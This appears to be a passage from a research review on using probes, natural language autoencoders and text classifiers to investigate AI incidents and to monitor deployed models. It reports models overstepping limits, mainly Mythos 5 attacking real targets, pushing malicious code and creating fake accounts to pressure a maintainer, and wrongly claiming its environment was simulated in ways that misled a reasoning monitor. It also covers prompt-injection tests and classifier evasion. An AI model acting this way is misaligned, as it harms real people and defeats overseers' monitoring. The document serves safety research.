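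The figure of 44 in 234 is hard to interpret. In one case the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one. That description may reflect doubt that the model did not state, or only that the page looked exactly like a real one. A useful control would be to run the same NLA on a simulated session that the model has no reason to think is real. If "real" appeared just as often there, it would not be a sign of doubt.

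The NLA also described some of Mythos 5's answers to questions as rationalisations. It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, since the model was writing out an argument that its situation was simulated. Šekrst and Geld's objection to NLAs also applies here.

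The result for the research model has a better comparison. In 210 answers, the model said it would not act against a real target and then carried on with its task. The NLA consistently described rationalising in 10 of them, and showed no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But at a rate of 10 in 210, finding no cases in the comparison group would be surprising only if the group had at least about 60 answers. Apart from one point in the original transcript, the tools found no evidence that this model was hiding doubts. This is only mildly reassuring, because an NLA can miss even a suspicion that a model states openly.

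Anthropic treats none of these readings as decisive. It puts the most trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Mythos 5's answers had already given Anthropic reason to suspect that the model's stated confidence was not genuine. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. The readings strengthened Anthropic's suspicion.

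So the internal evidence played a small part. Without it, Anthropic would still have had good grounds for finding that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic's interpretability team has since cited investigations like these as one reason for changing its research priorities, but that shows a need for better tools more than it shows what the current ones contributed.

### The UK institute's test

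The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

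*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines simulated replications of the test, the model's reasoning, and its answers to questions about what was in scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking the model was enough to reveal this mismatch, with no need to read its activations.

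Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes everything as simulated in its reasoning. This makes settling what the model believed less urgent. However, in a replication the model is right that everything is simulated. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of the runs in Anthropic's simulated version of a similar exercise, and in all of those runs it described the environment, or the people in it, as fake.

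They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. In Anthropic's September tests, a monitor that reads the chain of thought flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. OpenAI's estimate for its own reasoning monitor may therefore hold for agents that write openly about cheating but not for a model whose reasoning wrongly justifies its actions.

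### What it takes to look inside afterwards

Investigators can rebuild a model's activations from an incident by running the transcript through it again, even if nobody recorded them at the time. They need the weights of the exact version that acted. Anthropic still had the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 that was involved in a January incident, and could question it months later. Locking a model away after an attack, as OpenAI did, is sensible and need not prevent this analysis, because a forward pass over recorded text requires no tools or network access, and investigators can discard whatever the model outputs.

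The transcript has to match what the model read, token for token, but it doesn't have to record events accurately. For example, faked tool calls in METR's transcripts misreport what the computer did, yet a replay would still reproduce the agents' activations because the agents saw the same faked output. Missing text is a bigger problem because investigators can't recompute activations for it, and most of METR's transcripts lacked some activity.

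When a long session fills an agent's context, software typically replaces the older part with a summary. This happened twice in Mythos 5's session. After the second time, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40 percent. An investigator who replayed the full history instead of the summary would be studying a context the model never had.

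The tools also have to be fitted to each model. A lens takes little time to build, but an NLA needs more than a day of training even for a mid-sized open model, and a frontier model would need much more. A team with six days on site can't count on finishing an NLA, let alone measuring how often it is wrong, so developers would have to train and test these tools before an incident.

Running an NLA on every token of a transcript millions of tokens long is impractical, so investigators first have to use the text to choose where to look. Anthropic did this when it compared the NLA's output with the 234 actions at which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated.

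According to The Decoder, METR says outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers interviews and transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. An NLA is harder to share than a transcript because sharing one would reveal something close to the model's weights. Outsiders who wanted NLA readings would probably have to take them on the developer's own systems.

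## Combining probes and text classifiers in deployed systems, and setting the alarm

The incident investigators could spend days on a small number of transcripts, but a developer monitoring a deployed model has to check every exchange, often while the model is still writing. The developer also can't refuse many harmless requests without making the model much less useful. Probes use little enough compute to run on every exchange, but Alfano and colleagues note that they have usually been less accurate than language models that read the text. Developers therefore often combine the two.

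### Escalating a case or averaging its scores

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running the cheap and the expensive monitor once, and $r$ is the share of exchanges that the cheap one escalates.

Anthropic tested a cascade whose first stage was a text classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. If we set the second stage's compute, $c_2$, to 1, the cascade uses an average of $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, so a more efficient second stage would hardly help. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 percent of traffic reduces the average to about 0.055, an eighth as much.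 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 77 percent share and eightfold reduction.

A cascade also changes the error rates. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The probe escalates 95 of the harmful exchanges and 5 percent of the harmless ones, and the second stage blocks 90 percent of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The system then blocks about 86 harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. If it blocked everything the probe escalated, it would block about 50,000 harmless exchanges. The second stage cannot catch the five harmful exchanges that the probe missed, so developers set the probe's threshold low and accept many unnecessary escalations.

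Score fusion instead runs several monitors on the same case and computes one score from all of them, for example a weighted average of two logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

Suppose a probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and a text classifier gives it −1. Fusing the scores by averaging them with equal weights gives a logit of 1, or a 0.73 probability of harm. In a cascade where only the classifier's score determines the final outcome, the probability would be 0.27 and the exchange would go through. Fusion uses the strength of both scores, but it takes more compute because every monitor has to run.

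Combining scores helps only if the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each score harmful cases an average of two standard deviations above harmless ones, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, either monitor alone catches 37 percent of harmful cases. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, averaging the scores multiplies the variance of the noise by $(1+\rho)/2$. At the same false-positive rate, the average catches 69 percent of harmful cases if the errors are uncorrelated and 49 percent if the correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, it catches 37 percent, the same as one monitor, because the second score adds no information.

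As an earlier section explained, a text classifier with the model's weights and unlimited computing power could reproduce anything a probe detects. Real classifiers fall far short of that, so a probe can still correct some of their mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with a small text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the small classifier let fewer harmful answers through than averaging the two text classifiers, although the probe used far less compute than either. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, which inflates the results a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.

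### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The first version, from 2025, used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic reports that this version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

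An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. They then added a text classifier that needs less compute in front of it, and later replaced the added classifier with a probe.

The final system is both a cascade and a fusion. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations scores every exchange as the model generates its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's score still counts at this stage, because the verdict depends on

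$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the second stage and 500 end in a refusal.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid testers to look for ways past each one. A vulnerability is serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

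| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4 traffic. An updated second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of about three in the saving, and most of the rest comes from running that classifier on only a small share of exchanges.

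The refusal rates are less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. The 87 percent drop it reports, to 0.05 percent, is measured from the 0.38 percent of the original 2025 system. Anthropic's later reimplementation of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The small increase from the intermediate systems to the final one may not be due to the probe, because the rates come from different periods and the systems guarded different models. Still, the table contains no evidence that adding a probe reduced refusals.

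The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. If the final system were no more secure than the exchange classifier, testers would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they found one. Even at the rate for the oldest design in the table, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The figures do support the conclusion that the final system is not obviously weaker than designs that use many times as much compute.

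The second stage may make up for the probe's weaknesses. In offline tests, with the probe and both text classifiers set to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, the kind a filter for weapons questions is most likely to get wrong. A text classifier that reads the whole exchange can clear some of them.

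To keep long answers from setting off false alarms, the system smooths the probe's score as the model writes. If $s_t$ is the raw score at token $t$, the smoothed score is

$$\bar s_t = \beta s_t + (1-\beta)\,\bar s_{t-1}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly old scores fade. One stray token then can't trigger an escalation as easily, and the system has to store only one number between tokens. The offline tests cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so they don't establish how well the probe would do on the much longer sessions of a coding agent.

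Cunningham and colleagues say the system guards Sonnet 4.5. Their refusal and escalation figures come from a month of shadow deployment, from December 2025 to January 2026. In shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without acting on the scores. The figures are therefore good evidence about false alarms on real requests, but not about how users respond to being refused.

Anthropic has since extended its use of probes to cyberattacks, another kind of misuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced the new probes in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They said Anthropic might start blocking malicious traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this would create friction for legitimate security research.

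### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a different kind of cascade from Anthropic's, with two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the request passes. If it is above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack. Only requests in between go to a language model, which reads the text and gives a yes-or-no verdict. This reduces calls to the language model, but if the probe scores a harmless request above the upper threshold, the language model can't correct the error.

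The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained on 3,175 examples, none long, and tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a request placed before, after or between whole code repositories. The probe they selected computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful request stands out however much code surrounds it.

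| Monitor | Harmless ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe over all tokens | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
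| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first two probes perform reasonably well on short prompts but are nearly useless on long attacks. A probe that added up the highest token scores from 20 attention heads overcorrected, catching every long attack but flagging 82 percent of harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

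The researchers weighted the errors to compare monitors with a single number. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Flash and 3.71 percent for the smaller Flash-Lite. Of the conversations that became harmful over several turns, the probe missed 26 percent and Flash missed 14 percent.

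This ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. An appendix to the Gemini paper repeats the comparison with missed attacks counting a fifth as much, and the selected probe then does better than Flash, with an error of 0.88 percent compared with Flash's 1.32 percent. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the new weighting, but the prompted language model gives only a verdict, so its mistakes stay the same.

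A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than either alone. The paper gives the share of requests passed to Flash as 8 percent in some places and about 3 percent in others. Suppose it was 8 percent. If the probe had passed on requests at random, the error would have been

$$0.92 \times 2.64 + 0.08 \times 2.04 = 2.59$$

percent, which is hardly better than the probe's. The cascade did better because it passed on the requests about which the probe was least certain, where a second opinion is most likely to change a wrong answer. However, the error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain. The saving is much more certain. The researchers put the cascade's cost at about a fiftieth of running Flash on everything. By the cost formula, that would mean escalating only about 2 percent of requests if all requests cost the same, so the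 figure may refer to another setting or to escalated requests that were shorter than average.

The researchers choose the two thresholds by starting with a system that sends every request to the language model. They then let the probe handle the requests with the lowest and highest scores, working inwards from both ends. At each step, they extend whichever end adds less error per language model call saved. The error can even fall, because the probe is right about some requests that the language model gets wrong. A developer can stop at the lowest error or continue until the system fits its budget.

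Google has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and the paper says its findings informed that work. It doesn't say whether the deployed version uses this cascade. Its error rates come from test sets, so they can't be compared with the refusal rates Anthropic measured on live traffic. The paper also cautions that its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

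The choice of threshold depends partly on values. Anthropic deliberately set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so its classifiers block more harmless requests near the boundary to be more confident of catching harmful ones. Once a developer has decided how many false alarms it can accept, it still has to find a threshold that stays within that limit on new data. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that such a threshold exists or that it will catch anything.

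Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction, such as an order to send someone a file. The agent ran on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A monitor read the model's activations just after the planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the outcomes could vary because the model samples its output. For each case, Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and a catch if it flagged any unsafe one.

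One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instruction at least once. At 10 percent, it caught four. Unsafe attempts usually scored higher than safe ones, but the highest-scoring safe attempts evidently scored as high as nearly all the unsafe ones. Keeping false alarms rare requires a threshold above most of those safe attempts.

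Part of the problem is the number of chances a monitor has to be wrong. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless checks and a task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

so 40 percent of harmless tasks would set it off. With 20 checks the figure is 64 percent. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of tasks with ten checks, each check would need a rate of about 0.5 percent. Real checks on the same task are rarely independent. If all ten always agreed, the rate per task would stay at 5 percent, and if no two false alarms ever fell on the same task, it would be 50 percent. The rate per check therefore can't tell a developer how many users it will interrupt. Anthropic's 0.05 percent per exchange sounds negligible, but over a session of 100 independent exchanges it would add up to almost 5 percent.

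A developer also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. The strictest threshold that a set of harmless cases can supply is the highest score among them. Suppose we use that, and want to be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of future harmless cases will exceed it. We are wrong only if every one of our $m$ cases happened to come from the lower 95 percent of scores, which has a probability of at most $0.95^m$. We therefore need

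$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

or at least 59 independent harmless cases. A 10 percent budget needs 29 and a 1 percent budget needs 299. For a budget of 0.05 percent, the number is about 6,000, which is easy for a company with live traffic but more than many research benchmarks contain. Ten attempts at one task count as one case here, because they are not independent.

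With more harmless cases, the threshold can be lower. Gao had 100 for AgentDojo, enough to set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5 percent budget and the fifth-highest for the 10 percent budget. On another benchmark, where agents used a web-based customer database, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 harmless cases. That was too few to set a threshold for either budget, so Gao reported no detection rate. Having no false positives does not make a monitor successful if it never raises an alarm.

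A certified threshold can still fail if the new data differ from the data used to set it. On AgentDojo, the main activation monitor read only the last token of the request. Its threshold was set for a 10 percent false-alarm rate, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7 percent). A text-only monitor and one that combined text and activations each raised 15 (20 percent). If the calibration and test cases had been alike, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2 percent. More calibration data of the same kind would not have prevented the excess false alarms.

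An alarm can also go off less often in deployment than in testing. When Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of public chatbot conversations, it refused 0.038 percent of live traffic. To find out which way its own data have shifted, a developer has to measure the alarm rate after deployment, preferably for each kind of task. On AgentDojo, the text monitor at the 5 percent setting had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent overall but 14 percent in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

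### Where a joint monitor did better

Gao also tested monitors on two tasks where thresholds were easier to set. On one, the monitor had to recognise requests in which a lot was at stake for someone, and on the other, it had to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse. The table gives the share of positive cases that each monitor caught:

| Task | False-alarm setting | Text only | Activations only | Both |
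|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 10% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Planted instructions | 10% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 57.9% |

On high-stakes requests at the 5 percent setting, the joint monitor caught 26 points more than the text monitor (95 percent confidence interval, 15 to 43 points). It also beat activations alone, as we would expect if the two monitors made different mistakes. But the text monitor on this task looked only at words and phrases, so a language model reading the same requests might have closed much of the gap. At the 10 percent setting, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

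For refusals, the text monitor was a stronger baseline because it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The joint monitor still caught about 11 percentage points more cases than the text monitor at the 5 percent setting. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data, and excluding them reduced the improvement to 8 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the activations, since adding the text to them caught no more cases at that setting and slightly increased false alarms.

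Combining probes and text classifiers didn't improve detection of planted instructions at either setting. No joint monitor reached the 80 percent detection rate that Gao had required at both settings, although Gao chose that figure for the study and a lower rate could be acceptable for some uses.

Training a monitor for the false-positive rates that matter in deployment can help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao changed the training objective to reward good ranking only at false-positive rates below 10 percent. The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent setting it caught 81 percent instead of 78 percent and raised fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would therefore have picked the monitor that performed worse at that setting. A separate attempt at the 5 percent setting lowered the share caught from 72 to 57 percent, so the method is not yet reliable.

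These results don't show that the probes at Anthropic or Google would fail in the same way. Both of Gao's tests on agents used one small model and read activations from only one of its layers. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, short of the planned minimum of 40, and treating ten attempts as one case is a deliberately hard test. When Gao repeated the analysis with single attempts, detection rates varied widely from one attempt to the next, and only four of the ten versions had enough harmless cases to set a 5 percent threshold. Still, the checks apply to any monitor, because an AUROC alone doesn't show how often the alarm will go off or for whom.

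### Slower tools as a third stage

A cascade can have more than two stages. With a third monitor, the average cost becomes

$$C = c_1 + r_1 c_2 + r_1 r_2 c_3$$

where $r_2$ is the share of second-stage cases that go on to the third. At the rates in Anthropic's shadow deployment, sending every flagged exchange to a third stage would mean 500 cases per million. This makes tools affordable that would be absurdly expensive on all traffic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about 500 tokens to explain one activation, so explaining ten activations from each of those 500 exchanges would take 2.5 million tokens. Explaining every token of a million exchanges, each 1,000 tokens long, would take 500 billion.

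Attribution graphs would have to come later still. If a trained reader needs an hour or two for each graph, 500 graphs would take 500 to 1,000 hours, so graphs make sense only for the few cases that keep puzzling reviewers. Neither tool is fast enough to use in deciding whether to interrupt an answer. Both could help reviewers afterwards, for example to form a hypothesis about why a probe keeps flagging harmless chemistry questions. The developer could then test that hypothesis by collecting new examples and retraining the probe.

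NLAs are poorly suited to giving the final verdict. Nobody knows how often they are wrong about what a model is doing with a text, and their explanations come without a calibrated score, so a developer can't yet set a threshold that keeps false alarms under a chosen limit. Suspicious words in an explanation may also make a reviewer more confident in a false alarm. It would be safer to use the explanations as leads and to run NLAs on some unflagged exchanges for comparison. In those exchanges, reviewers might also find harm that the first stage missed and that would otherwise never reach the later stages.

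No published monitoring system appears to use NLAs or attribution graphs in this way. The second stage is a text classifier in Anthropic's system and a prompted language model in Google's. The closest precedent is Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 security incidents, but that was a one-off in which people chose where to use the NLA.
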